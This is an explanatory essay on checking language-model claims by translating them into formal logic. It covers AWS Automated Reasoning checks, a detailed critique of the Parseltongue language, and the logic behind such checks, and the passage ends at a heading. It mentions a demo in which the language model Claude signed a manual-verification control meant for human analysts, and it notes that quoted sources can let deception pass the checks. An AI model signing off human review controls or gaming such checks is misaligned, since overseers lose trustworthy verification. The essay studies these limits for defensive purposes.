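# Detecting ungrounded and inconsistent statements by making language models write in a checkable formal language

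## What a checkable language can rule out

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. This procedure doesn't ensure that the text is accurate. Models invent court cases and misreport documents they have been given. People call a statement a hallucination when the model's sources or the facts do not support it, whatever the cause. A careful reader can often spot hallucinations, but models produce text far faster than anyone can read it.

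One proposed remedy is to have the model state its claims in a formal language, or to have a second program translate them into one. A formal language has exact rules for what counts as a sentence and for what follows from what, so a program can check both. In arithmetic, for example, anyone who knows the rules can see that "3 + = 7" isn't a sentence and that "3 + 4 = 8" is a false one, without knowing what was being counted. The hope is that a program can check claims about parcels or sick leave in a similar way, and reject or mark any claim that has no source or contradicts the others.

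How far this gets depends a great deal on the kind of mistake, and a very small example is enough to see why.

### One answer in English and in logic

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot when a parcel will arrive. The chatbot can read the shop's order record and the carrier's terms, and it answers in four sentences.

| In English | In logic | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel left the warehouse on 3 March. | s = 3 | order record, line 2 |
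| It went by express. | E | order record, line 3 |
| An express parcel arrives within two days of leaving. | E → a ≤ s + 2 | carrier's terms, clause 5 |
| So the parcel will arrive by 5 March. | a ≤ 5 | the three claims above |

Here s is the day in March the parcel leaves, a is the day it arrives, E means "the parcel went by express", and the arrow means "if … then". Turning the English into formulas is called formalisation, and a formalisation is faithful if it keeps the meaning.

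The line and clause numbers in the right-hand column ground the first three claims. Grounding is the link from a claim to a source that a checker can look up, such as a quotation, a database entry or the output of a tool. The arrival date has no source of its own, so it must be entailed by other claims. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever they are. Here, the parcel went by express, so a is at most s + 2, and since s is 3, a is at most 5. The recorded chain from "by 5 March" back to the order record and the carrier's terms is the conclusion's provenance.

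A solver does the logical work. It decides only whether a set of formulas can all be true together, in which case the set is consistent. This is enough to test entailment, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when they are inconsistent with its negation. In the example, the negation of the conclusion is a > 5. The solver finds that s = 3, E, E → a ≤ s + 2, and a > 5 cannot all be true, so the premises entail the conclusion.

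### Four ways to go wrong

Suppose instead that line 3 of the order record is blank, and the chatbot wrote "It went by express" because most parcels do. The grounding check catches this claim, E, because the program finds no entry in the record to support it. The solver alone would have missed it, because E contradicts nothing. The arrival date depends on E, so a program that has kept the provenance can flag both as unsupported.

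Suppose instead that the chatbot adds a fifth sentence, taken from the carrier's tracking page, saying that the parcel will arrive on 7 March. Every claim now has a source, so the answer passes the grounding check. It fails the consistency check, because a = 7 and a ≤ 5 cannot both be true. The check can't show which claim to drop, since the tracking page may be right and the carrier's terms optimistic. The consistency check should run before any conclusions are examined, because inconsistent premises entail everything. A chatbot that kept both claims could validly derive any arrival date, including one in the past. This is because an argument is valid when no situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false, and no situation makes inconsistent premises true.

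A conclusion that does not follow from its premises is a subtler fault. If the chatbot keeps its three premises but concludes that the parcel will arrive by 4 March, the premises still all have sources, and there is no contradiction because the parcel could arrive on the 4th. But when the solver tests the premises together with the negation of the conclusion, a > 4, it finds that a = 5 satisfies them all. This is a counterexample, so the entailment check fails.

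The last fault is harder to detect. The warehouse clerk typed 3 March, but the parcel left on the 6th. The chatbot's answer and its formulas are exactly those in the table. Its claims have sources and agree with one another, and the conclusion follows from them, so all the checks pass. But the parcel arrives on the 8th. A better solver wouldn't help, because nothing the program has to work with shows that the typed date is wrong. Another source, perhaps a scan from the driver's handset, might expose the mistake, but it would do so by contradicting the false claim, which turns the fault into an inconsistency.

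A checker is sound if everything it accepts has the property it checks for, which here is "has a source, or follows from claims that have one". The clerk's date has that property, so the checker is working correctly when it accepts the date. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that rejects every text is sound. How many good answers the checker accepts therefore matters just as much.

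Truth, honesty and grounding are separate properties, and a statement can lack one while having the others. A claim is true if it matches the world. A speaker is honest if she says what she believes, even if she is mistaken. A claim is grounded if a checker can trace it to a source. If the chatbot guessed "express" and happened to be right, its claim is true but ungrounded. The clerk's date is grounded but false. A dispatcher who knows that the van has broken down but still reads "5 March" off the screen to a customer gives a grounded answer that she does not believe. The checks test grounding and the logical relations between claims. They can't detect what an answer leaves out or whether the speaker believes it, so "lie detector" is a poor name for them. With language models, it is partly convenient that the checks don't depend on belief, since people disagree about whether these models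 believe anything.

### Translate, check, report

Chatbots don't normally write in formal notation such as s = 3, so a working system usually translates the text into the formal language, checks it with a solver, and reports the result in English. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a system of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* contains a worked example. An employer uploads a staff handbook, and the software extracts rules from it, including one that anyone who works full-time and has more than 12 months of service is eligible for parental leave. An employee then writes that she is full-time and has been there for 18 months, and when she asks whether she can take parental leave, the chatbot tells her yes.

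First, language models sort this exchange into premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true). Second, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic compares them with the rules. The third step returns a finding. VALID means the claim follows from the premises and the rules, and the finding lists the rules that prove it. INVALID means the claim contradicts the rules. SATISFIABLE means the claim could be true or false, and the software gives one scenario for each case. IMPOSSIBLE means the premises contradict each other or the rules. The employee may have described herself as both full-time and part-time, or somebody may have entered "employees are eligible" as a fact without the conditions, so that the rules conflict with what she wrote. The application can show the finding to a person, or pass the violated rules back to the language model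 and have it rewrite the answer.

Only the middle step comes with a mathematical guarantee. AWS acknowledges that the solver's result is right only if the translation is, and language models can make mistakes when they translate. Even a slightly incomplete variable description can cause errors. If tenureMonths is described only as "how long the employee has worked", the models may fail to turn "2 years" into 24, or may ignore the phrase altogether. To catch such errors, several models translate the same text independently, and the software bases its confidence score on the share of them that produce equivalent formulas. The customer sets the confidence threshold, and raising it lets fewer mistranslations through but sends more text back as ambiguous. Agreement is decent evidence of a faithful translation, but models that learned from similar text can share a misreading, so the evidence is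 weaker than one might expect from the number of models.

Translation also loses some meaning because the formal language has no way to express it. In AWS's example, a student writes that he can hand in his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the rules mention doctor's notes but have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the finding may well be VALID. The software would probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, which helps if somebody reads the list.

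In the parental-leave example, the software ties each rule to numbered statements in the handbook, so a reviewer can trace the 12-month condition to the line it came from. The employee's 18 months of service has no such grounding, because she supplied the figure herself. If she has really worked there for only eight months, the finding is still VALID, for the same reason that the clerk's typing error passes every check on the parcel.

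### From Leibniz to Parseltongue

The idea is much older than computers. In the 1670s the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz was planning a written language, the universal characteristic, whose signs would combine as ideas do, so that reasoning would become calculation and a fallacy would be a calculation error. Couturat (2012) recounts in *The Logic of Leibniz* that two philosophers in dispute would pick up their pens and say "Let us calculate!" Leibniz never finished the language. Later logicians built much of what he wanted, but few people care to write in their notations. In the 1990s researchers at the University of Zurich tried to remove that obstacle with Attempto Controlled English, a subset of English strict enough for a program to translate every sentence into logic without ambiguity. Fuchs, Schwertel and Torge, in *Controlled Natural Language Can Replace First-Order Logic*,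 used it as the front end to a program that tests whether statements can be true together. The idea also appears in fiction. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a novel by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, nobody can lie in Parseltongue, the snake language of the Harry Potter books. One reader of the novel suggested that speaking Parseltongue in real life would mean speaking in logical statements and supplying a proof with each, and a programmer has since named a working checking language Parseltongue.

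Parseltongue, the fictional language in HPMOR, guarantees that speakers are honest. The real languages offer a different protection, because a program that compares claims with an order record cannot test honesty. In *Chapter 107*, the villain repeatedly orders Harry to answer in Parseltongue. At one point Harry guesses in ordinary English what a rival is planning, and the villain makes him say in Parseltongue whether he believes it. Harry says yes, which establishes that he believes the guess but leaves the guess itself as uncertain as before.

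### Two meanings of "inexpressible"

Leibniz wrote to a correspondent in December 1678 that chimeras "couldn't be written in these characters", meaning those of his characteristic. Couturat, in a study first published in French in 1901, says that a practised calculator will be unable to write what does not follow, or will at least notice it on the page. A claim that a language makes falsehoods "inexpressible" could therefore mean either that nobody can write the bad sentence at all, or that anybody can write it but it shows up at once as unsupported.

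The strong version is possible for some faults through grammar alone. If a language requires every claim to include a pointer to a source, a claim without one is ungrammatical, like "3 + = 7". Grammar can't rule out false claims in this way. A language that lets the chatbot write s = 3 must also let it write s = 6, because some parcels do leave on the 6th and the two formulas have the same form. Leibniz could hope for more because he was thinking of truths of reason, such as 3 × 3 = 9, which follow from the rules for the signs alone, unlike facts such as when a van left a warehouse.

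A restricted vocabulary also makes some statements impossible to write, whether they are true or false. One example in the AWS documentation allows four kinds of leave: parental, medical, bereavement and personal. No formula in that language can be about a sabbatical. But the AWS software checks English that a chatbot has already produced, so a sentence about a sabbatical remains in the chatbot's output but goes unchecked. The restriction would prevent such sentences only if the chatbot had to write in the formal language and nothing else could reach the customer.

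Most working systems use the weaker meaning and mark the sentence. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks run only in "detect mode". They return findings, and the customer's own application then shows the answer, rewrites it or asks the user for more information. Refusing the sentence instead would block true claims along with false ones. With line 3 of the order record blank, a strict system could not tell the customer that the parcel went by express, even though it probably did. A system that marks sentences can give the likely date and label it unsupported, though the label's usefulness depends largely on whether anyone pays attention to it.

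## A close reading of one system: Parseltongue

Parseltongue is a small programming language for writing down what documents say, with an engine that checks the result. The programmer who built it alone describes it as "designed to make lies inexpressible" and means this literally. But the engine accepts unsupported lines and marks them, so lies are inexpressible in a weaker sense at most.

PyPI (2026), the public index of packages for the programming language Python, lists fourteen releases of Parseltongue between 1 March and 28 April 2026. The page for the first release, PyPI's *Parseltongue*, gives the fullest description of the design. The author objects that the usual remedy for hallucination, finding the right documents and giving them to the model, isn't enough, because a model with perfect documents can still invent a fact, misquote a source or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.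 Parseltongue therefore has the model rewrite each document as formal statements with quotations attached, and the engine keeps track of them.

### The five directives

The syntax comes from Lisp, a family of programming languages that puts the operator first, so (> 15 10) means "15 is greater than 10". Every statement begins with one of five keywords, which the author calls directives. The examples here come from the documentation's main demonstration, about a company's quarterly revenue.

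| Directive | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fact | names a value found in a document | revenue-q3-growth is 15 |
| axiom | asserts a formula, about particular facts or as a general rule | revenue-q3 is greater than 0 |
| defterm | defines a concept, often as a calculation | bonus-amount is base salary times bonus rate if growth beats the target, otherwise 0 |
| derive | evaluates a formula and records which statements it used | revenue-q3-growth is greater than growth-target |
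| diff | sets two values for one quantity side by side and recalculates whatever depends on them | reported growth against growth computed from revenue |

In full, the first of these looks like this:

```
(fact revenue-q3-growth 15
  :evidence (evidence "Q3 Report"
    :quotes ("up 15% year-over-year")))
```

Axioms and terms can carry evidence in the same way. This is unusual for axioms, which in mathematics are simply assumed. Another demonstration builds arithmetic from field notes about apples, citing the sentence "An empty basket contains zero apples" as evidence for the number zero. A note that the order of combining doesn't matter supplies the rule a + b = b + a. Another rule says that adding zero changes nothing. A derive statement substitutes 3 for the variable in that rule to get 3 + 0 = 3, and the two rules together give 0 + 3 = 3. The quotations only show that somebody wrote the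 rules down, so notes containing a false rule would have grounded it just as well.

The derive directive is simpler than the entailment test in the parcel example, where the arrival day was unknown and a solver had to search for a counterexample. In the revenue example, the facts fix every value, so the engine only checks whether 15 is greater than 10. For general rules, it substitutes particular values and evaluates the result. The documentation doesn't describe any search for counterexamples.

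### Matching the quotations

When a user registers a document, the engine indexes the position of every word, which makes later searches fast. To check a quotation, it first normalises both the quotation and the document in six steps, which remove differences in capital letters, list markers, hyphens, punctuation, very common words and spacing. PDF files often split words across lines, and scanned pages contain stray characters, so an exact comparison would reject many accurate quotations.

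The engine then gives the match a confidence score and compares it with a threshold. In the documentation's example, the threshold is 0.7 and "Q3 revenue was $15M" passes with a score of 0.95. A missing comma or a change of case lowers the score only slightly. By default, dropping a word such as "not", "all" or "never" lowers it much more, because losing one short word can change the meaning, as when "revenue did not fall" becomes "revenue did fall". With a lower threshold, the engine accepts more quotations with scanning errors, but also more altered ones. The author publishes no figures on how often the matcher accepts an altered quotation or rejects a good one.

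A match shows that the quoted words are in the document, but not that the fact follows from them. If a model copied the quotation correctly but typed 51 instead of 15 as the value, the quotation would still match, because the matcher doesn't check the value. It doesn't check the words around the quotation either, so a report that read "analysts wrongly assumed that Q3 revenue was $15M" would pass as support for the $15 million figure.

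The organisation that publishes the code, sci2sci, accepts in its *FAQ* that a model can pick the wrong quotation. It relies on the engine's other checks to expose the error when the fact conflicts with something else. This works if another statement bears on the same number, but these checks can't catch a misread figure that appears only once.

### The flag that spreads

A fact can also have weaker support, or none. If the writer describes its origin in plain words, such as "Management memo, not digitised", the engine treats it as unverified. If the writer gives nothing, the engine's consistency report lists the fact as having no evidence. In both cases the engine keeps the fact and lets later statements use it.

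It also flags every conclusion derived, directly or indirectly, from an unverified fact as a "potential fabrication". If the model invents the base salary in the bonus calculation, any conclusion about the bonus gets the flag, and so would a departmental budget that included the bonus. The finding that the company beat its growth target is not flagged, because it doesn't depend on the salary.

This is probably the most useful part of the design. Someone checking a long report by hand can concentrate on the base facts and leave the arithmetic to the engine. The label is harsh, though, because an accurate figure from a memo that nobody has scanned is not a fabrication.

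Parseltongue allows manual sign-off for such cases. An analyst who has seen the paper memo can vouch for the figure with a command called verify_manual. According to the author, the signature turns an error into a warning, but the statement still counts as unknown.

The signature is a control meant for a human analyst, but a language model can fill it in. *AI2AI Quick Assessment*, a sci2sci demonstration that evaluates a start-up for investors, applies tests such as "monthly churn < 2%", where churn is the share of customers who leave. Three of the tests are signed "Claude", the name of Anthropic's language model. The diagnostics list signed tests, including the one on churn, as manually verified, and report errors for two other tests that have no evidence. The name is at least visible, so readers can see that Claude signed the churn test and decide how much weight to give the signature.

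### Four passes through a language model

Few people will want to write this notation by hand. In sci2sci's *Quickstart*, language models write the formal logic and the user guides them. The packaged software does this in four passes, each with its own request to the model.

In the first pass, the model reads the documents and the user's question, and writes facts, axioms and terms with quotations attached.

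In the second, it writes derivations and diffs, but it sees only the names and types of the earlier statements, not their values. For example, it has to decide how the numbers revenue-q3-growth and growth-target relate before learning that they are 15 and 10. The author wants the model to reason about structure instead of guessing numbers. Hiding the values should also make it harder for the model to pick whichever formula gives the answer the user seems to want, although a name like "beat-target" still reveals a lot.

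The third pass is a cross-check. The model now has all the values and looks for other ways to compute the same quantities. Each attempt must end in a diff, so the engine, rather than the model, compares the results.

In the fourth pass, the model writes an answer in English and tags each claim with the name of the formal statement behind it. A reader can follow the tag to the value, the derivation and the quotation. If the documents contradict each other, the answer opens with a warning.

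The last pass has a weak point because its output is ordinary prose. The software can look up every tag, but the documentation describes no step that compares a sentence's wording with the statement its tag points to. A model could write "growth was disappointing" and tag it with the 15% figure, and the tag would still work. The documentation itself contains a mild mismatch of this kind. It describes the revenue figures in one source as "audited", although the quotations beneath describe them only as "actual".

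A single model normally handles all four passes, so the third can easily miss a misreading made in the first. For high-stakes work, sci2sci recommends several independent extractions, reasoning that a model taking shortcuts is unlikely to produce extractions that agree. As with AWS's parallel translations, this would still miss a misreading that they all share.

### Four states and Kleene's tables

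Parseltongue's standard library also has a finer way to grade claims than verified and unverified. The author explains it with Schrödinger's cat, an imaginary cat in a closed box. The claim "the cat is alive" is observed if someone has opened the box and found a live cat, and refuted if they found a dead one. If someone has lost the box, the claim is unobservable, because nobody can ever find out. While the box is still closed, the claim is superposed, meaning that every outcome is possible, including that the claim will turn out to be unobservable.

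The first three states form an ordering, with refuted at the bottom, unobservable in the middle and observed at the top. A claim that joins several others with "and" takes the lowest grade among its parts, so one refuted part refutes the whole. Superposed claims stay outside the ordering until someone checks them. The grading uses no probabilities, although the quotation matcher turns a confidence score into a pass or a fail.

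The rule for the three ordered states goes back at least to 1938, when the American logician Stephen Kleene published tables for a logic with a third value besides true and false, for computations that never return an answer. In these "strong" tables, an "and" statement is false if either part is false, whatever the other part is. Kleene also described "weak" tables, in which one undefined part makes the whole statement undefined.

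| First claim | Second claim | Parseltongue | Kleene, strong | Kleene, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| observed | observed | observed | true | true |
| observed | unobservable | unobservable | unknown | unknown |
| observed | refuted | refuted | false | false |
| unobservable | unobservable | unobservable | unknown | unknown |
| unobservable | refuted | refuted | false | unknown |
| refuted | refuted | refuted | false | false |

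Parseltongue follows the strong tables in every row. For example, the claim that the parcel left on 3 March and went by express is false if the order record shows that it left on the 6th, even if nobody can find out whether it went by express. The author's slogan that "hallucination is contagious" would suit the weak tables better.

The fabrication flag does behave in the weak way. Suppose a conclusion says that revenue rose or the chairman resigned, and it lists both claims as its sources. A verified rise in revenue is enough to make the conclusion true, but the documented rule still flags the conclusion if the claim about the chairman is unverified. This causes some false alarms, but it's a reasonable choice for a tool whose users want to know about anything doubtful.

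Kleene's third value covers both the lost box and the closed one. Separating them is useful because it's worth sending someone to open a closed box. But the author's rules don't fully settle how superposed claims combine with others. If the parcel left on the 6th and nobody has yet looked up the service, one rule makes the compound refuted because one part is refuted. Another rule keeps the superposed part out of the ordering, which suggests that the compound has no grade yet. In Kleene's strong tables, the compound is false. sci2sci lists a tutorial on epistemics that might clear this up, but has not finished it.

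A larger limitation is that grades of this kind can't reveal contradictions. Suppose the box is lost, and a model writes that the cat is alive and the cat is not alive. Each half is unobservable, so the whole is graded unobservable too, even though it can't be true. Strong Kleene logic has the same limitation. The author says elsewhere that a claim counts as true only if it holds under every valid combination of observations and their consequences. That standard is stricter and better, but applying it requires considering the possible cases together, as a solver does, and a rule that uses only the grades of the parts can't do that.

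### The $30,000 bonus

The revenue example shows how the diff directive handles contradictions. A user asks whether a company beat its growth target and what bonus is payable. The third-quarter report gives revenue growth as 15%, and the target is 10%. The bonus is 20% of base salary and comes to $30,000, which implies a salary of $150,000.

Another document, the targets memo, gives revenue of $210 million for the second quarter and $230 million for the third. From these the system computes growth a second time:

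(230 − 210) / 210 ≈ 0.0952, or 9.52%

The diff replaces 15 with 9.52 and recalculates everything that depends on it. "Beat the target" changes from true to false, and the bonus drops from $30,000 to $0. The sample answer reports an inconsistency, and a reader can trace each side to the quotations that support it.

Listing the consequences is a good idea. If the second figure had been 12%, the two numbers would still have disagreed, but the company would have beaten its target on either one and the bonus would have stood. A busy reader could reasonably leave that mismatch for later.

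The documents in this example don't contradict each other, however. The 15% comes from the phrase "up 15% year-over-year", so it is growth since the third quarter of the previous year, while the 9.52% is growth since the second quarter. Both figures are right if revenue was $200 million in the third quarter of the previous year, because 200 × 1.15 = 230.

The translation introduced the mistake. The quotation includes the words "year-over-year", but the fact's name, revenue-q3-growth, omits them, leaving the engine with only that name and the number 15. A diff assumes that its two sides are values for the same quantity, which the engine cannot test. The documentation explains a divergence as either a value the model fabricated or a disagreement between sources, but here the two values measure different things.

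A false alarm like this can still be useful, because whether the bonus is payable depends on which kind of growth the target refers to, and someone should check. A person who follows the tag to the quotation will see "year-over-year" and probably work out what happened. But a payroll program that acted on the diff automatically would withhold $30,000 from an employee who may well have earned it.

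The same confusion may affect another demonstration. One example in sci2sci's *Demos* uses two papers on fecal calprotectin, a protein that doctors use as a marker for inflammatory bowel disease. One paper reports high sensitivity, meaning that the test detects most people who have the disease. The other challenges its specificity, because levels also rise in people with other conditions. Parseltongue derives contradictory conclusions from the two papers and flags a conflict. But a test can be both sensitive and unspecific. It might detect 95 of 100 patients with the disease and also come back positive for 300 of 900 patients without it. The papers may disagree about whether the test is worth using, but the findings in the demo's summary are compatible.

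### Fifteen million or 230 million

The documentation contains a more serious mismatch that the engine does not report. A second version of the revenue example, which introduces the core language, begins with a fact called revenue-q3, which has the value 15 and the quotation "Q3 revenue was $15M". A later fact, revenue-q3-abs, has the value 230 and a quotation giving third-quarter revenue as $230 million. The example treats both as figures for the same company and year, but they differ by a factor of about fifteen.

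The sample consistency report lists two issues, the mismatch between 15% and 9.52% and the lack of a quotation supporting the growth target. It doesn't mention the two revenue figures because the example's only diff compares growth rates. The engine treats revenue-q3 and revenue-q3-abs as unrelated, though a human reader would infer a connection from their names.

This sample report is a comment in the code, and the author may well have typed it by hand. Under the documentation's rules, a real run should find more. The example never registers the targets memo, so the engine has no text to search for the memo's quotations, and the conclusion that the company beat its target should inherit a flag from the unquoted target. But the first release can report only four kinds of issue: a quotation that the engine can't find, a statement without evidence, a conclusion that rests on unverified evidence,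 and a diff whose sides disagree. None of these would cover the two revenue figures.

One more line of code, a diff between revenue-q3 and revenue-q3-abs, would have exposed the problem, but it's hard to know when such a line is needed. The example has only five facts, which make ten pairs, and a person can look through those in a minute. Two hundred facts make 19,900 pairs. Most of them are pointless to compare, so someone has to select the useful ones. In the packaged software, the language model does this during its third pass. If it hasn't identified two figures as describing the same thing, it's unlikely to write a diff between them.

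If both figures had the same name, the engine's default settings would expose the conflict, because they block any redefinition of a statement until someone retracts the old one. But the setup that the documentation recommends for language models turns this protection off so that a model can revise its facts between passes. The $230 million would then overwrite the $15 million.

A solver would do only a little better. It tests all the formulas together, so nobody has to register a comparison, but "revenue-q3 = 15" and "revenue-q3-abs = 230" can both be true unless someone connects the names by adding that the two are equal. In either kind of system, a clean report means the engine found no conflict among the comparisons and connections somebody wrote down, but a reader can easily take it to mean that the documents agree.

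### The author's claims and concessions

sci2sci's *Parseltongue*, the project's home page, promises that the language "eliminates LLM hallucinations". The FAQ is more careful. There sci2sci claims to eliminate statements that have no grounding or that nothing else depends on, and to find the ones that produce contradictions. It expressly does not claim to eliminate lies, because a lie can rest on facts or present them incompletely. It calls such cases deception and declares them out of scope.

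This is an honest account of what the checks can do, but it's hard to reconcile with the claim that the language makes lies inexpressible. Parseltongue mostly marks careless inventions, and a competent liar could get past the checks by supplying quotations. "Eliminate" is a strong word even for the narrower claim, because the engine leaves marked statements in place until somebody removes them.

If a fact interacts with nothing else, the engine issues a separate warning, and sci2sci classes the fact as hallucinated. The warning is useful for maintaining documentation, since a fact that nothing uses is often out of date. But a company report might correctly state that the head office is in Leeds and support this with an exact quotation. If no calculation uses that fact, it counts as a hallucination under sci2sci's definition, although few people would call it one.

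The FAQ also discusses a model that claims 2 + 2 = 5. According to the FAQ, the model would first have to quote a source, and the false rule would then conflict with many others as soon as the engine substituted numbers into it. This is probably right for arithmetic, because the rules about numbers are tightly connected. Facts about a business are connected much more loosely, which is why $15 million and $230 million could both appear without causing a conflict.

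The kind of solver that AWS uses can establish whether a whole set of simple formulas is consistent. Parseltongue's author explicitly describes diffs as a practical way to catch contradictions, but not a proof that there are none. sci2sci is therefore wrong in its most ambitious claim, that no system could technically provide more guarantees than Parseltongue does.

### Demonstrations as evidence

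The evidence that Parseltongue works consists of demonstrations. A later version of PyPI's *Parseltongue*, from April 2026, lists fifteen of them. The package also includes several hundred unit tests, which are small programs that check whether each part of the code does what its programmer intended. Neither PyPI nor sci2sci reports a benchmark, and there appears to be no independent test.

Some of the demonstrations suit the method well. In one, a specification requires login tokens to expire after 30 minutes, limits each user to three sessions, and forbids MD5, an old and insecure method of scrambling data. The program under review lets tokens last an hour, allows five sessions and uses MD5 for session identifiers. Parseltongue reports every difference. Here it's obvious which values to compare, and a limit of three sessions means the same thing in both documents. Comparing software with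 its specification is probably a much better use for the language than interpreting a financial report.

Ten of the fifteen demonstrations involve no language model and show only what the engine does with a prepared translation. The riskier step is getting a model to translate faithfully and specify the right comparisons. Only the other five test that step, and they use material whose faults the author already knew.

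One example does show a model's own mistakes. An earlier version of PyPI's *Parseltongue* opens with a screenshot of a critique that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in a document for validating Parseltongue's core module. The engine marked facts in the critique red because they had no grounding, and the author concludes that the critique has no factual basis. That may be true, but the red marks alone don't establish it. Critics often complain that something is missing, and they have no sentence to quote for something that isn't there. For example, a correct remark that a program never checks its users' passwords could easily be marked red.

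A proper test would run Parseltongue on documents with known errors, including some that the tool's author had not seen, and count the errors it missed and the false alarms it raised. It would also run the same model on the same documents without Parseltongue, since a model that reads them twice may catch much of what the engine catches. Until someone runs such a test, the demonstrations show only that the engine can catch certain faults, not how often it does.

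Besides the demonstrations, the author appeals to theorems by Turing and Gödel and claims that consistent, well-grounded deception becomes exponentially harder as it grows. That claim is mathematical, so no number of demonstrations could settle it.

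## What logic and complexity theory establish

Logicians worked out most of what a checkable formal language can guarantee long before language models existed. Their theorems hold only under certain conditions, which people often leave out when they cite the theorems in arguments about AI.

### What a sound checker guarantees

A program that checks inferences is sound if it accepts a conclusion only when the premises entail it. So if the premises are true, every conclusion a sound program accepts is also true. The length of the argument doesn't matter, because no permitted step leads from true statements to a false one.

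Soundness does not guarantee that the premises are true. Suppose a report rests on ten premises, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even if a perfect checker confirms every inference in the report, there is about a 40% chance that at least one premise is false. The conclusions might still be true in that case, but the proof would not guarantee it.

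A checker is sound if it accepts only conclusions that follow from the premises, and complete if it accepts all of them. The famous impossibility theorems mostly limit completeness rather than soundness. A checker can return "unknown" whenever a problem is too hard and still be sound.

### The cost of checking consistency

Logicians call a set of formulas consistent, or satisfiable, if some assignment of values makes all of them true. In propositional logic, the simplest case, each basic claim is either true or false, and formulas combine these claims with words like "and", "or" and "not". The obvious way to check consistency is to try every combination of true and false values. Ten claims have 1,024 combinations, but thirty have more than a billion.

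No known method can quickly decide, in every case, whether a set of propositional claims can all be true together. This problem, called propositional satisfiability, is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of NP. Whether such a method exists is the open P versus NP question. NP-completeness describes the worst cases, which staff handbooks rarely produce. In practice, solvers often handle many thousands of claims, because one conflict can rule out a huge number of combinations at once.

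First-order logic adds "every" and "some", so it can express "every parcel has a sender". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every set of first-order formulas, whether the set is consistent. A program can search through all possible derivations and will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but if there isn't, the search may never end. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable, because a program is guaranteed to reach only one of the two answers.

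Working systems avoid the problem by using less expressive languages. The parcel example needs only "if … then" and whole-number addition and comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether each statement in its language is true. The theory of the real numbers is decidable even with multiplication, which is enough for growth rates and bonuses.

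Another option is Datalog, a language of if-then rules about a fixed list of named things. For a fixed set of rules, the time needed to derive every consequence grows only polynomially with the length of the list. But plain Datalog can't express "the parcel went by express or by standard post" without saying which. Description logics, which people use to define categories in medicine and biology, are more expressive but take more computation. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* that the worst-case time is exponential for a basic description logic and grows even faster for a richer one.

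### How one contradiction proves everything

The conflict between the carrier's terms and the tracking page shows how classical logic lets a program derive anything at all from a contradiction. The derivation takes four lines:

1. The parcel will arrive by 5 March. (carrier's terms)
2. The parcel will arrive by 5 March, or the shop owes the customer £1 million. (from line 1, since an "or" statement needs only one true part)
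3. The parcel will not arrive by 5 March. (tracking page)
4. The shop owes the customer £1 million. (from lines 2 and 3, since the first part of line 2 is false)

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* calls this "explosion". A checker can avoid it by stopping at the first contradiction, but large collections of documents usually contain some. Two memos that disagree about a date could then make a company's whole knowledge base unusable.

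A paraconsistent logic is one without explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every statement. The philosopher Nuel Belnap described a well-known version in the 1970s for computers that receive information from several people who may disagree. For each claim, the computer records separately whether anyone has said it is true and whether anyone has said it is false. A claim can therefore be marked true only, false only, both or neither.

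With these values, the step to line 4 fails. "The parcel will arrive by 5 March" is both true and false, and "the shop owes £1 million" is only false. Line 2 counts as true because its first part is true, and line 3 counts as true because that same part is also false. Line 4 is not true at all, so the step leads from true statements to a false one, which the logic doesn't allow. The logic can therefore keep the contradiction about the parcel without letting it prove that the shop owes £1 million.

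Blocking the rule behind line 4 has a drawback, because people use that rule every day. For example, if a parcel went by express or by standard post, and it didn't go by standard post, then it went by express. Belnap's logic can't allow this inference in general, since the sources might conflict about whether the parcel went by standard post. A practical system should probably allow it wherever the sources agree.

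### A language model inside the logic

Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic to handle a different unreliable source, the language model itself. Their model supplies truth values, whereas the models in AWS's system and in Parseltongue translate text into formulas. The reasoning program asks the model to evaluate basic claims such as Nonaddictive(valium) and uses its own logic to evaluate the claims built from them.

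The program separately prompts the model to verify each claim and to refute it. It instructs the model to end the verification with either "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY", and to end the refutation in a similar way. The program can repeat both prompts several times and take the majority answer.

| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | How the logic treats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
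| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | contradictory (a "glut") |
| no | no | undetermined (a "gap") |

In one example, the claim is that America was discovered in 1492. The model does not verify it, because people were living there long before, and does not refute it, because it is accurate as European history. The result is a gap that a single true-or-false question would have hidden.

The program then stores the pair of answers permanently, because models often answer the same question differently when asked again, and a proof is worthless if a premise changes value halfway through.

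The logic is the philosopher Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment. It blocks the explosion argument earlier than Belnap's logic does, because the step from line 1 to line 2 is also invalid. Each half of a pair can also be undefined, for cases where the model returns no usable answer. As in Kleene's weak tables, an "or" statement is undefined if any part of it is, so line 1 can be true while line 2 is not.

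Allen and colleagues prove that the logic's proof procedure remains sound and complete when a model supplies the values of the basic claims. This is unsurprising, because a sound procedure gives correct inferences under every possible assignment of values to those claims, and a store of a model's answers is one such assignment. Conversely, any assignment could be the contents of such a store, so an inference is valid for all assignments exactly when it is valid for all such stores.

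The theorem would still hold if the program tossed a coin for each answer and stored the results. Allen and colleagues state clearly that their theorems concern how the reasoner treats the values, and that the quality of the values is a matter for experiment. The title's "sound and complete" is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the conclusions are reliable.

### The factuality experiments

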